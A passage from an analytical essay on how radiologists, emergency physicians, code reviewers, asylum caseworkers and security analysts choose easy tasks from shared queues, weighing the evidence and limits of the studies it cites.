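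The two studies found different drawbacks partly because they measured different things. Ibanez and colleagues measured how long doctors took over each case, not how long patients waited. Lagzi and colleagues measured turnaround, which includes so much waiting that 20 seconds of searching would hardly be noticeable. So radiologists on the platform may also have lost time looking through the pool, and patients with difficult scans at the outsourcing firm may also have waited longer.

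A radiologist who draws from a shared pool can avoid a poorly paid scan entirely by leaving it to someone else, so searching for a better-paid one may be worth it for her even if it makes the group slower.

The outsourcing firm's radiologists preferred cases they expected to finish quickly, while those on the platform preferred cases that paid well relative to the work involved.

Neither study shows that radiologists should always read scans in order of arrival. The slowdown at the outsourcing firm is a reason not to make doctors search for the next case, and they would lose less time if software could put the list in a good order for them. On the platform, the hospitals had already ranked the scans, and the delays happened because radiologists didn't follow the ranking.

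### Whether the readings were right

Neither study measured diagnostic accuracy, which matters more to a patient than 20 seconds of a doctor's time. A slower reading might be more careful, which would justify some of the extra time. But a doctor who leaves the difficult scans until the end of a shift might miss more in them.

A randomized trial of mammogram reading found that the order of cases had no significant effect on cancer detection, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Changing order of mammogram readings not linked to improved cancer detection rate*. In batches of more than 40 cases, radiologists called back fewer women as they read on. The trial is limited evidence about radiologists who choose their own cases, because the researchers set the order and screening mammograms are much more alike than the scans on a general worklist.

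Kagan did measure errors, in the online experiment with virtual grocery orders. Participants made errors on 17.2 percent of the three-product orders they chose ahead of a larger, older one, compared with 9.0 percent of those they filled in order of arrival. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Kagan compared orders filled by the same participant. Kagan concluded that careless people tend to choose easy orders, and that choosing them doesn't cause the carelessness.

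Another result supports this. Before the main task, all participants filled five orders in a fixed sequence. Those who later picked more easy orders had needed more attempts in that round, although they were just as fast as the others.

However, the comparison within participants is too imprecise to rule out an effect of picking. It used only the 54 people who made an error on some orders and not others, and within its margin of error, picking could have cut the odds of an error by more than half or more than tripled them.

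Kagan also suggests that differences between people may explain the poorer performance that earlier studies linked to easy-first ordering. Such differences are unlikely to explain the slowdown among radiologists. Ibanez and colleagues' model compares each doctor with herself, so the result can't arise just because careless or slow doctors deviate more than others.

The time it takes to judge a case's difficulty better explains the difference between the two studies. Kagan's participants could see the size of every order at a glance. Those who often picked easy orders spent 23.7 seconds per round on the list, and the others spent 22.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kagan points out that a radiologist may have to look at the images to judge how difficult a scan is.

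### When software labels the easy scans

Software can now help identify easy cases before a radiologist opens the scan. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, radiologists could read each examination in a viewer with AI support or in one without it. The worklist already showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal, and the AI viewer had a tab with only those examinations for fast reading.

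Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the examinations labeled normal, then switched programs and read the rest without AI. The researchers learned of this from feedback sessions and changed their analysis plan. This practice left fewer cancers to find in the AI group, so a simple comparison of detection rates would have been biased against the AI.

A preference for easy work doesn't fully explain the habit. Radiologists meet to compare their marks on suspicious examinations, and marks made in one program didn't display properly in the other. A radiologist whose colleagues used the ordinary viewer therefore had a practical reason to read suspicious examinations there too. Still, radiologists were using a label meant to help with diagnosis to sort the list.

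Hospitals can also have software set the order. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read them again at least four weeks later in an order set by AI. The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

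The order can't explain all of that difference. In the second session, AI also drafted parts of the reports, and the median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds. The radiologists had also seen the images before. If they shared the X-rays equally, each had about 132 to read, which would take less than five hours at 2 minutes each. The average of more than 14 hours therefore suggests long interruptions in the first session.

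Radiologists may now have more chances to choose their next case than they did when Ibanez and Lagzi's teams collected their data. Hall (2026), in *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology*, cites research in which turnaround times for radiology reports rose 110 percent over ten years, with 87 percent of the increase in 2022 and 2023. If reports take longer because more scans are waiting, radiologists' lists have grown too, and doctors at the outsourcing firm skipped ahead more often when their lists were long.

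## Emergency physicians and the patients they pick up first

Emergency physicians often choose patients from a shared pool, like the radiologists on the remote-reading platform. *One at a Time?* (Hathaway, Kagan and Jones, 2026) describes how this works in five American emergency departments. After a nurse assesses a new patient, the patient appears on a tracking board, a screen that shows each person's bed, age, sex, main complaint, urgency and time since arrival. A doctor who is ready for a new patient claims one with a click.

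Doctors at those hospitals generally give priority to sicker patients and those who have waited longer, according to Hathaway and colleagues. Studies of other hospitals have found that doctors' choices also depend on how many patients they already have and how far into the shift they are.

### A fuller caseload and easier picks

The 2017 working paper by KC and colleagues covers more than 90,000 visits to one East Coast hospital over two years. Patients waited in a shared electronic queue, and doctors picked from it while still treating others. Doctors had about four patients in their care at a time, on average. Triage nurses rated 18 percent of patients low acuity, and KC and colleagues counted these patients as easy.

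They estimated doctors' preferences with a logit model, a standard method for studying choices. The model gives each waiting patient a weight, w, which is higher for patients whom doctors are more likely to pick. The chance that a doctor picks patient j is that patient's share of the total weight:

P(j) = wⱼ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a doctor with four patients in her care has no preference among three waiting patients, one easy and two hard, so she picks the easy one a third of the time. The model's coefficient for caseload is 0.166, so each additional patient in her care multiplies her odds of picking the easy one by e^0.166, or 1.18. Her chance of picking the easy patient rises to 37 percent with five patients in her care and 49 percent with eight.

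The odds of a doctor picking an easy patient rose by 18 percent for each additional patient in the doctor's care. These odds are the chance of picking an easy patient divided by the chance of picking a hard one. The increase was between 15 and 19 percent in versions of the model with other adjustments. The number of patients in the whole department made almost no difference once the model accounted for the doctor's own caseload.

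The authors argue that patients arrive at random, so the mix of patients available shouldn't depend on how busy a particular doctor is. But that mix also depends on which patients doctors have already taken. If they take the sickest first, a doctor with eight patients in care may find mostly minor cases left. The formula accounts for this by comparing each patient with the others waiting. However, the results table has only about one observation per visit, so the estimate may come from a simpler comparison of easy and hard pickups.

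Adding a separate term for each doctor greatly improved the model's fit, so some doctors must have taken far more easy patients than others. Perhaps some of them spent whole shifts on minor cases. A doctor on such a shift might carry more patients, all easy, without having chosen them because they were easy. The separate terms would correct for this only if each doctor always worked the same kind of shift. The paper mentions only a common queue, so this is a possibility rather than a known flaw.

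The version published in 2020 uses six years of data and renames the behavior "task completion preference". Its estimate may be lower than the earlier version's, since Fast Company reported that each additional patient in a doctor's care was linked to an 8 percent higher chance of an easy pick. The difference between odds and chances explains only part of the gap. If 18 percent of picks are easy, an 18 percent increase in the odds is a 14 percent increase in the chance.

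One of the authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On a website where her co-authors account for the data in their joint work, Staats wrote in 2023 that Gino had no part in collecting, analyzing or reviewing the hospital data KC and colleagues used.

### Quicker patients or quicker doctors

Easy patients left the hospital's emergency department much sooner after pickup. For a doctor with no other patients, an easy patient's time in care was about 59 percent shorter than a hard patient's (a coefficient of −0.88 on the logarithm of time in care). Each additional patient in the doctor's care adds 0.062 to the coefficient, so the difference shrinks to 47 percent with four patients in care and 32 percent with eight, and disappears at about 14. Doctors were therefore most likely to choose easy patients when the time advantage was smallest.

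KC and colleagues present the shorter stays as a short-term gain in productivity, but this comes close to restating what "easy" means. They define easy tasks as quicker ones, identify them by low acuity, and then find that low-acuity patients leave sooner. This doesn't show that a doctor who picks easy patients gets more done, because it compares kinds of patients and could have come out much the same if a computer had assigned every patient at random.

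A patient's time in care also differs from the time the doctor spends on that patient. A doctor with four patients can examine one while the others wait for blood tests or scans, so a patient who stays an extra hour doesn't necessarily take up an extra hour of the doctor's day.

In a department that can't keep up, picking easy patients first could still raise the number treated, as it raised output by 12 percent in the earlier example of an overloaded list.

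Relative value units (RVUs) measure the work involved in treating a patient. In the working paper, an easy patient brought in about 3 fewer RVUs than a hard one, while the average for all patients was 5.15. In the published version, KC and colleagues report that doctors who favored easy patients seemed at first to treat more people per shift, but had lower output after adjustment for complexity. Favoring easy patients helped doctors keep their treatment times more consistent, but the researchers also link the habit to slower learning.

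This study compares easy patients with hard ones, so it is compatible with the slowdown that Ibanez and colleagues found when radiologists read cases out of order. KC and colleagues also point out that choosing an easy task need not take extra time if choosing a hard one requires just as much searching. An emergency physician has to look through the waiting patients either way, while a radiologist at the outsourcing firm could open the next case without searching.

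Doctors are also hard to rank by speed because they see different patients. Chang, Baugh and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Emergency Physician Length of Stay Rankings and Patient Characteristics*, studied 62 doctors and about 265,000 visits. The quarter of doctors whose patients stayed longest saw people with more existing illnesses than the quarter whose patients stayed the shortest. When the researchers adjusted for the patients each doctor saw, 39 of the 62 doctors moved to a different quarter of the ranking.

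### Easier patients late in the shift

Chang and Obermeyer (2020), in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, studied how doctors' choices of patients changed during a shift. Their data covered 294,915 visits to an academic hospital from 2010 to 2015, again with 62 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care. Unlike the remote radiologists, these doctors had no direct financial incentive to choose particular patients.

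The researchers sorted each doctor's patients into groups of five by the order in which the doctor saw them. The last group included everyone from the twenty-first patient on. Patients in that group were younger, healthier and less urgent than those at the start:

| Average for patients seen | First five | Twenty-first onward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Existing-illness score | 1.1 | 0.7 |
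| Urgency score (1 is most urgent, 5 least) | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The odds that a patient was in one of the two most urgent categories were about half as high at the end of a shift as at the start. Patients picked up early in a shift were more likely to have a complaint with many possible causes, such as fainting or general weakness, while those picked up later more often had cuts or skin problems.

The age difference of about five years was much larger than the differences between doctors. The fifth of doctors with the oldest patients saw people only 1.8 years older, on average, than those seen by the fifth with the youngest.

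However, doctors saw an average of 19 patients per shift, so many shifts had no twenty-first patient. Doctors probably reached that number more often when their patients were quick to treat, so patients at the end of these busy shifts may have been easier than average to begin with. Chang and Obermeyer adjusted for when patients arrived, but not for how many patients the doctor saw during the shift. The true change within a shift may be smaller than it appears in the table.

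A heavier caseload is unlikely to explain the change, because emergency physicians are usually caring for fewer patients in the last hours of a shift. Chang and Obermeyer suggest that doctors may want to leave on time or avoid handing a complicated patient to a colleague. They also mention fatigue as a possible explanation.

Chan reports in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* that doctors also accept fewer patients near the end of a shift. This makes their choice of patients harder to interpret, because a doctor with time for only one more might reasonably choose someone whose treatment she can finish.

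In the first four hours of a shift, providers took a median of 3.25 hours to decide what should happen to a patient, according to a study that Hanna summarized for JournalFeed. In later hours they took 2.62 hours, 38 minutes less. Some of that difference could come from doctors choosing easier patients late in a shift, which would make them look faster.

### When only one doctor is on duty

Doctors' patients can differ even if the doctors don't choose them. A doctor who mostly works on Monday mornings will see different people from one who works on Saturday nights. Chang and Obermeyer adjusted for the time, day and month of arrival, but this may not remove all of the difference between shifts.

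The hospital's night shifts offered another way to check whether doctors saw different patients during the day because they chose differently. A single doctor had to see every patient between midnight and 7 a.m., so differences due to choice should have shrunk during those hours. Differences due to something else about the doctors or their records could have persisted.

The researchers found no statistically significant differences between doctors in the age, urgency or existing illnesses of the patients they saw at night. They tested for differences with an F statistic, which compares the variation between doctors with the variation that chance alone would produce, and is about 1 if doctors don't differ. For urgency, it was 1.3 at night and 4.5 during the rest of the day.

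The design is sound, but the night sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Only 40,925 patients arrived at night, about a sixth as many as during the rest of the day. With fewer patients per doctor, the F statistic falls toward 1 even if the differences between doctors stay the same. The middle column below shows roughly what it would have been at night if doctors had differed just as much as they did during the day, assuming that the same doctors shared the night shifts:

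| Patient characteristic | Day | Expected at night if nothing changed | Observed at night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urgency | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Age | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Existing illnesses | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The observed figures are close to the expected ones, so the data fit daytime-sized differences between doctors about as well as they fit no differences. A more informative test would estimate the size of the differences at night, with a margin of error, and compare it with the daytime size. The night-shift test also can't show why patients became easier as a shift went on, because it compared doctors with one another.

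### The complaints that residents leave

A patient's complaint also affects how soon a resident claims that patient. In *Cherry Picking Patients*, Patterson, Batt and colleagues (2016) studied 30,382 patients over a year at a university emergency department. They measured pickup time, which is how long a patient waited in a treatment room before a resident claimed them.

Residents were quickest to claim patients with ankle injuries, allergic reactions and wrist injuries. They took longest to claim those with abdominal problems, numbness or tingling, and vaginal bleeding. The researchers compared the rates at which residents claimed different waiting patients, using a proportional hazards model that adjusted for urgency, vital signs, age, sex, race, how the patient arrived, how long the patient had already waited, and how crowded the waiting room was.

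Patterson and colleagues suspect that residents preferred patients who needed simpler tests and had clearer diagnoses. That explanation fits wrist injuries better than allergic reactions, which residents might hurry to treat because some become dangerous. The researchers adjusted for nurses' urgency ratings, which makes danger a less likely reason, but those ratings may not reflect everything that worries a doctor.

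Training also affects which cases a resident finds easy. *Cherry Picking Patients*, a summary by McCoin (2021), describes a study of nine years of records from one academic medical center, in which surgery residents had about twice the odds of treating patients with cuts. Surgery residents stitch wounds regularly, so choosing these patients could reflect expertise as well as a wish for easy work.

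Male residents had 33 percent lower odds than female residents of treating patients with breast-related complaints, and 27 percent lower odds of treating patients with vaginal bleeding. Obstetrics and gynecology residents had 79 percent lower odds of treating men with genital or urinary complaints, though the true reduction could be as small as 15 percent. A preference for easy cases doesn't readily explain these patterns. Residents may have avoided examinations that they or their patients found uncomfortable, and some patients may have asked for a doctor of a particular gender. The records list who treated each patient, which isn't always enough to tell who made the choice.

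The study covered only six complaints, chosen partly because they might reveal such patterns, so it can't show how common selective pickup is overall. McCoin suggests assigning patients by rotation, or giving residents the kinds of patient they have seen least.

### The effect of familiar colleagues

Since skipped patients fall to colleagues, relationships between doctors may affect whom they pick. *Physician Discretion and Patient Pick-up* examined this at two emergency departments. When doctors were more familiar with the colleagues on their shift, they picked up patients at a higher rate and treated more at once. Patients waited less, and the study found no sign that treatment took longer.

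The effects were stronger near the end of a shift and for patients in severe condition. Chang and Obermeyer's results raise the most concern about those same hours and patients. The authors interpret the effects as a sign that doctors are willing to put in more effort among people they know. A doctor may also be less comfortable leaving a difficult patient to someone she works with often, though the study didn't observe doctors' reasons.

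Going by KC's study, the larger caseloads of doctors in familiar groups should have pushed them toward easier patients, yet their pickups increased most among severe patients. A full caseload therefore doesn't affect all doctors the same way. But doctors who know their colleagues well may also differ in other ways, such as how long they have worked at the hospital, which could explain part of the result.

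### Whether skipped patients were harmed or only waited

None of these studies shows that a skipped patient became sicker because doctors took someone easier first, and most weren't designed to detect it. KC and colleagues started timing at pickup, so their measure of speed leaves out how long skipped patients waited. They also didn't examine those patients' medical outcomes.

The danger depends on how urgently the waiting patients needed care. The Kenan Institute's *Institute Insights*, a summary of the research from Staats's university, describes doctors as choosing among "non-urgent patients", which would make serious harm less likely. But the working paper compares low-acuity patients with everyone else, and everyone else made up 82 percent of patients. At Chang and Obermeyer's hospital, 16 percent of patients were in the two least urgent of five categories, close to the 18 percent whom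 KC's team counted as easy. If the two hospitals' patients were similar, KC's "hard" group probably included many patients with moderately urgent conditions and some who were seriously ill.

Chang and Obermeyer didn't follow skipped patients either. Leaving a complicated patient for a doctor who is just starting a shift could even help, because it would avoid a handoff from one doctor to another. Handoffs were associated with stays about 17 minutes longer across Hathaway and colleagues' five hospitals. Chan found that doctors spend less time on patients accepted near the end of a shift, and that those patients' care costs more. A sick patient might therefore do better waiting a few minutes for the next doctor, but not if nobody is about to arrive or the patient is getting worse.

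The delays that Patterson and colleagues measured were usually short. Half of all patients had a resident assigned within 6 minutes of reaching a room, and three-quarters within 15, so most people with an unpopular complaint probably waited only a little longer. But numbness can be a sign of a stroke, and a few minutes may matter for the rare patient whose urgency the triage nurse has underestimated. The study measured pickup times, not medical outcomes, and the study McCoin describes didn't establish whether patients fared worse either.

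A click doesn't necessarily mean that the patient sees a doctor, either. Doctors in Hathaway's study often claimed several patients within minutes, which the authors call batching. When at least two unclaimed patients were available, the typical doctor batched about 29 percent of the time, though individual rates ranged from 4 to 65 percent. Doctors batched less when they were already caring for more patients, and more when many patients were unclaimed.

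Patients whom doctors claimed in pairs stayed about 7 minutes longer than comparable patients claimed one at a time. For groups of five or more, the difference was about 30 minutes. The researchers assume that the first patient in a group waits no longer than usual, so they attribute all of the delay to the others. On that assumption, the average delay was between 9 and 12 percent of a patient's stay, depending on the hospital.

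Batching may not have caused the whole delay. The researchers measured each stay from arrival, so it included any wait before a doctor claimed the patient. Doctors batched more when more patients were unclaimed, and some of those patients may already have waited a long time. The researchers adjusted for how busy the department was, but that may not fully account for each patient's earlier wait.

Batching can still keep patients from a doctor who is free. By default, the tracking board shows a doctor only her own patients and unclaimed ones. Unless she opens the full list, she won't see a patient whom a colleague claimed ten minutes ago but hasn't yet visited.

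## Code reviewers, caseworkers and security analysts

Programmers who review one another's code often choose their next item much as emergency physicians do. Many software projects require someone other than the author to review a change before it goes into the shared code. On GitHub, a website where people store and develop software, a proposed change is called a pull request, and accepting it is called merging.

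Code reviewers can often see how big a change is before they open it, which is harder for a radiologist with a list of CT scans. Google's review tool labeled each change by size, according to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017). Changes of 30 to 99 lines were "medium-size", and those over 300 lines got increasingly disparaging labels as they grew.

### Who picks the next change

Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, studied ten developers at a multinational company who thought aloud during 34 real reviews. Many reviews began with a list of waiting changes, from which the developers chose based on how much time they had, how big each change was and how urgent it seemed. One team lead said you might fit in either a couple of small changes or one big one. A software architect also considered whether someone else could do the review, and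 another developer usually took the oldest change.

Each change needed approval from only one or two teammates, so the list worked partly as a shared pool. Reviews took from 1 to 75 minutes, and a developer with 20 minutes before a meeting could reasonably put off a long one. The study shows that these reviewers had a choice, but because it covered only ten people in one department, it can't show how often reviewers in general favor easy changes.

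Reviewers can also ignore a request. Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers*, studied 230,090 proposed changes in four open-source projects where a change's author invites particular people to review it. Depending on the project, between 16 and 66 percent of changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. Two of the best predictors of a response were facts about the reviewer rather than the change: how often that person had taken part before and how much code they had written.

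### Size and the wait for a first reply

If reviewers favor small changes, large ones should wait longer for a first response. *Understanding the Time to First Response In GitHub Pull Requests* (Hasan, Macedo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 111,094 pull requests from ten projects. It counted only replies from people, because in one project bots gave the first reply 97 percent of the time.

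In five of the ten projects, pull requests that waited more than a week for a human reply changed more lines of code than the others. In four projects they also touched more files. All of these differences were small, meaning a Cliff's delta between 0.147 and 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen slow pull request is larger than a randomly chosen fast one, minus the chance that it is smaller. Ignoring ties, the slow one was therefore larger in roughly 57 to 67 percent of pairs.

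In four projects, pull requests also waited longer when more of them were open, and in two of those projects the difference was medium-sized. The number of open pull requests therefore predicted a long wait at least as well as the size of the change did. The study left out pull requests that no person ever answered, so it can't show whether large ones were more likely to go unanswered.

In *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests*, Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) studied 20 large projects and measured the size of pull requests in commits, the separately saved steps that make up a change. Pull requests with an average or slightly above-average number of commits tended to get the fastest replies, which isn't what one would expect if reviewers always took the smallest first. But commits are only a rough measure of work, since one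 commit can contain five lines or five thousand. The researchers dropped the number of changed lines from their model because it was closely correlated with the number of commits.

Their model wasn't very good at predicting waits either, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of what determines how long a pull request waits must lie outside the 21 characteristics they measured.

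*Review Participation in Modern Code Review* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 196,712 reviews from the Android, Qt and OpenStack projects to find what predicts whether a change will get no reviewer, no discussion or a slow first reply. The best predictors were mostly historical. For example, a change was more likely to attract reviewers if earlier changes to the same code had attracted many, and more likely to get a slow reply if earlier replies had been slow.

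Changes that introduced new features were also more likely to get a slow first reply. Thongtanunam (2017), in a dissertation that includes the same study, had predicted this, reasoning that new features may take more effort to examine. This is some of the better evidence that reviewers put off demanding work. However, larger changes were more likely to be discussed, possibly because reviewers find more to say about them.

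### Why the total time tells us less

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the idea that small changes go first. It compares size with the time from submission to merging for 845,316 merged pull requests from 100 popular projects. The rank correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the larger of two changes always takes longer. Results were similar for 401,790 reviews from two other review tools. The paper concludes that making a change smaller doesn't speed it up.

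The correlation of 0.26 is weak, but it was positive in all ten programming languages and on every day of the week. It could reflect a mild preference for small changes, or large changes might tend to take slightly longer for some other reason.

The study also covers only changes that projects eventually merged. If a reviewer merges six simple changes within an hour and never replies to four difficult ones, the median time to merge is under an hour and the four neglected changes don't appear in the data. If large changes are more likely to be neglected, a study of merged changes will understate how much size matters.

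Total time includes the wait for a first reply. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in *Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021) that this wait was the most important factor in how long a pull request with comments stayed open. So if reviewers strongly preferred small changes, Kudrjavets and colleagues should have found a stronger correlation, at least among changes that were eventually merged.

### Changes written by AI agents

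AI coding agents now submit pull requests. Deciding whether to accept them is closer to approving an agent's actions than reading an X-ray is. Much of the research uses the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 code repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Many studies use a smaller set from better-known projects. The version in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories.

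*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories that at least 500 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. Projects merged 61 percent of them and rejected the rest. About 11 percent had no comment from a person. In an earlier study cited by *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 61.4 percent of agent pull requests had no record of human review. The 11 percent figure is probably so much lower because it comes from popular projects and counts any comment, while the earlier study counts reviews.

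Projects also merged larger agent changes less often, according to a 2026 study by Ehsani and colleagues that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes. Most of the rejected changes they examined by hand were duplicates, had failed builds or tests, or had been abandoned by reviewers.

In these data, an abandoned pull request most closely resembles a patient whom every doctor skips. But the two findings are separate, and they don't show that reviewers abandoned large changes in particular. Large changes might have failed more often because they broke more tests.

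Reviewers seem to deal quickly with the agent changes they accept. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge was shorter for agent pull requests than for human ones in every month studied. One possible reason is that some agent pull requests were merged without review, and those merges are not evidence of which changes reviewers prefer. In May 2025, 34 percent of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review, though by February 2026 the share had fallen to 13 percent.

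Another possibility is that the person who merges the change is the one who asked for it. AIDev doesn't separate agents that act on their own from agents responding to a developer's request. A developer who asks for a fix and accepts it ten minutes later hasn't picked it over anyone else's work. The quick merges may also come from a few agents that people use for simple jobs. Of the 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), more than half came from a single agent, OpenAI Codex.

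Some agent pull requests are accepted quickly and others are abandoned. Easy-first reviewing would produce this pattern, but that doesn't mean reviewers' choices caused it.

### Slow to read, or badly written

Large changes may wait longer for approval for reasons other than reviewers avoiding them. Reading 800 lines takes longer than reading 8, so a large change would take longer to approve even if a reviewer opened it immediately. Large changes may also have more problems, and a reviewer who is waiting for the author to fix them isn't avoiding work.

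Some evidence supports the second explanation. Hasan and colleagues read 100 pull requests that had waited more than a week for a first reply and found that 15 were incomplete when submitted. Khatoonabadi and colleagues examined waits that their model had predicted wrongly and noted that reviewers usually hold off until a change passes its automated tests.

But many changes that waited a long time needed very little work. In a much larger set of about 1.6 million pull requests, Hasan and colleagues found that 36 percent of those that waited over a month for a first reply closed within a day of getting it. They examined 50 of these, and in 37 the reviewer simply merged the change soon after looking at it. Ten had been incomplete at first. Those 37 changes evidently weren't bad and probably weren't very hard to review, so poor quality and a preference for easy work don't explain their wait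 well. The reviewers may just have overlooked them.

Even so, the long-waiting pull requests were somewhat more troublesome than average. Of all the pull requests in that set, 53 percent closed within a day of the first reply.

*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found that, on the Gerrit review tool, the share of first replies that approved the change stayed within a fixed range whatever the change's size. This suggests that large changes were not much worse in quality than small ones, unless reviewers also read large changes less carefully.

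Rejection is also a poor measure of quality. A study cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* found that only 35.7 percent of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent, so a large change that nobody merges may still be good.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when a reviewer first opened each change, what else was on the list at the time, and whether the change had passed its tests. Each explanation makes a different prediction about changes of equal urgency:

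| Why a large change might wait | When a reviewer would open it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers prefer small changes | Later, if smaller changes arrive after it |
| It takes longer to read | As soon as a small one, but approval takes longer |
| Reviewers need a long free period | Later on days full of meetings, whatever else arrives |
| It is unfinished or broken | Later only if it fails its tests or the author is still working on it |

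The first row is the most useful test, because later arrivals can't delay a large change if reviewers work in order of arrival. Ibanez and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared radiologists' lists with and without a quick case.

Public review records usually show when someone submitted, commented on or approved a change, but not when a reviewer opened it and decided to do something else. Thongtanunam points out that they also don't record how long reviewers spent reading. A company could collect both kinds of data from its own review tool.

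### When managers decide that easy claims go first

In December 2022, Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, promised to clear a backlog of 92,000 asylum claims by the end of 2023, The Sunday Post reported. These "legacy" claims dated from before June 28, 2022. By November 30, 2023, 18,366 remained, 82 percent fewer than in June 2022, according to *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI).

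The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, had staff from other departments process straightforward ones. Over 13,000 adults and nearly 500 children received asylum this way. The Home Office's own decision-makers could then concentrate on complex claims.

About 4,500 complex asylum cases remained by late December 2023, according to IPPR's *The asylum backlog*. Managers decided which staff would handle which claims, so this was an assigned queue, although the remaining cases resemble what caseworkers would leave if they kept choosing easy claims. An earlier report, ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021*, found little sign of sorting by type of case. Only people receiving asylum support got priority, and their decisions came an average of 40 days sooner in 2019 and 1.5 days sooner in 2020.

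The remaining claims aren't evidence that the complex ones suffered from this arrangement. If the complex claims took longest, they would have finished last anyway, and they may have moved faster because someone else was handling the simple ones. Similarly, CTs have to wait if a radiologist reads ten X-rays first, but not if a second reader takes the X-rays.

The target did affect how the department closed claims. Since June 2022, 22 percent of all decisions had been withdrawals, which close a claim without settling whether the person needs protection. The inspector, David Neal, complained that the department counted withdrawals as "outcomes" and that only one withdrawal had gone through formal quality assurance. Counting every closed claim as an outcome gives managers a reason to want quick closures, regardless of who chooses the order of cases.

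The target didn't cover people who applied after June 2022. Of 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023, 56 percent had no final outcome by September 2025, according to a National Audit Office analysis that Bancroft reported for The Independent. Nearly half of those unresolved cases were claims withdrawn, disqualified or suspended, and the Home Office didn't know what had happened to the people. Appeals and later policy changes may explain much of the delay, so the legacy drive isn't responsible for all of it. Still, a deadline that covers only some claims gives a department good reason to leave the others until later.

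### Security alerts

Security analysts at companies investigate automated alerts about possible attacks. Companies differ in who chooses an analyst's next alert. A survey described in Security Magazine found that 36 percent of organizations have analysts work from a common queue, 36 percent assign them to particular kinds of threat, and 28 percent divide them into tiers by skill and responsibility. A common queue may let analysts choose their next alert, or it may give them alerts in a fixed order.

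In another survey, more than a third of security managers and analysts said they ignore alerts when the queue is full, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The respondents worked at US companies and at outside firms that monitor security for clients, and said around half of their alerts were false alarms. Ignoring an alert because it is probably false is triage rather than a preference for easy work.

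Analysts may still feel pressure to favor quick alerts. In a 2019 survey by the security company CriticalStart, only 41 percent said their main job was to analyze and fix threats, down from about 70 percent a year earlier. Most now described it as closing investigations or alerts as quickly as possible, according to Dark Reading's *Overburdened SOC Analysts Shift Priorities* (2019). Analysts could do that by choosing easy alerts or by spending less time on each one, and the surveys didn't track which alerts they opened first.

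## Why the easy item gets picked

A radiologist who reads ten chest X-rays before two abdominal CTs may simply be following the money, if the X-rays pay better for the effort. She may also want to spare herself some concentration, enjoy finishing things, or want a shorter list. Perhaps she is afraid of missing something on the CTs. Or she may have a good reason, such as training in chest imaging or a shift that ends in ten minutes. On most days all of these would lead her to the X-rays, so her choice alone says little about her motive. The motives predict different behavior only in certain situations:

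| Possible reason | What the worker would choose | What should weaken the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out of line with effort | The item with the most pay per minute, even a long one | Flat pay |
| Avoiding mental effort | The least demanding item, even if it pays less | Rest, or a large enough reward for demanding work |
| Pleasure in finishing | An item the worker can complete soon | Dividing long items into parts |
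| Relief under load | Whatever shortens the list fastest | A short list |
| Avoiding blame | The clearest item, even a long one | Sharing the decision with someone |
| Expertise or lack of time | Items that suit the worker's training or the time left | Equal training, or plenty of time left |

### When pay is flat or favors the other choice

Pay clearly matters to some people, such as the remote radiologists who took scans that paid well for the work involved. But the emergency physicians Chang and Obermeyer studied differed in which patients they took, even though they had no direct financial incentive to choose particular ones.

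The hospital figures in the working paper by KC and colleagues also give little sign that easy patients paid better. An easy patient brought in about 47 percent as many RVUs as a hard one and, when the doctor had four patients in her care, stayed about 53 percent as long. Easy patients therefore brought in slightly fewer RVUs per hour of their stay. This comparison is rough because a patient's stay isn't the same as the doctor's working time.

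Hathaway and colleagues directly tested how pay affects a different habit, claiming several patients at once. In their simulation, 203 healthcare workers claimed patients from a shared pool. When pay depended on a participant's own output, claiming several patients at once paid best, and 94 percent did it. When pay depended on the group's output, claiming one at a time paid best, but 94 percent still claimed several. In a separate sample of 73 emergency physicians under group pay, 73 percent also claimed several.

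A one-sentence reminder that claiming several patients can leave a partner idle reduced the practice by 17 percentage points in both samples. Physicians who claimed several said they wanted to stay busy and described it as an ingrained habit. They were seeking more work, so laziness is a poor explanation for everything doctors do with a shared list.

### When nobody else can take the skipped item

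If workers skipped hard items only to leave them for colleagues, they would stop preferring easy items when they worked alone. Differences between emergency physicians did seem to disappear when one doctor worked alone at night, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

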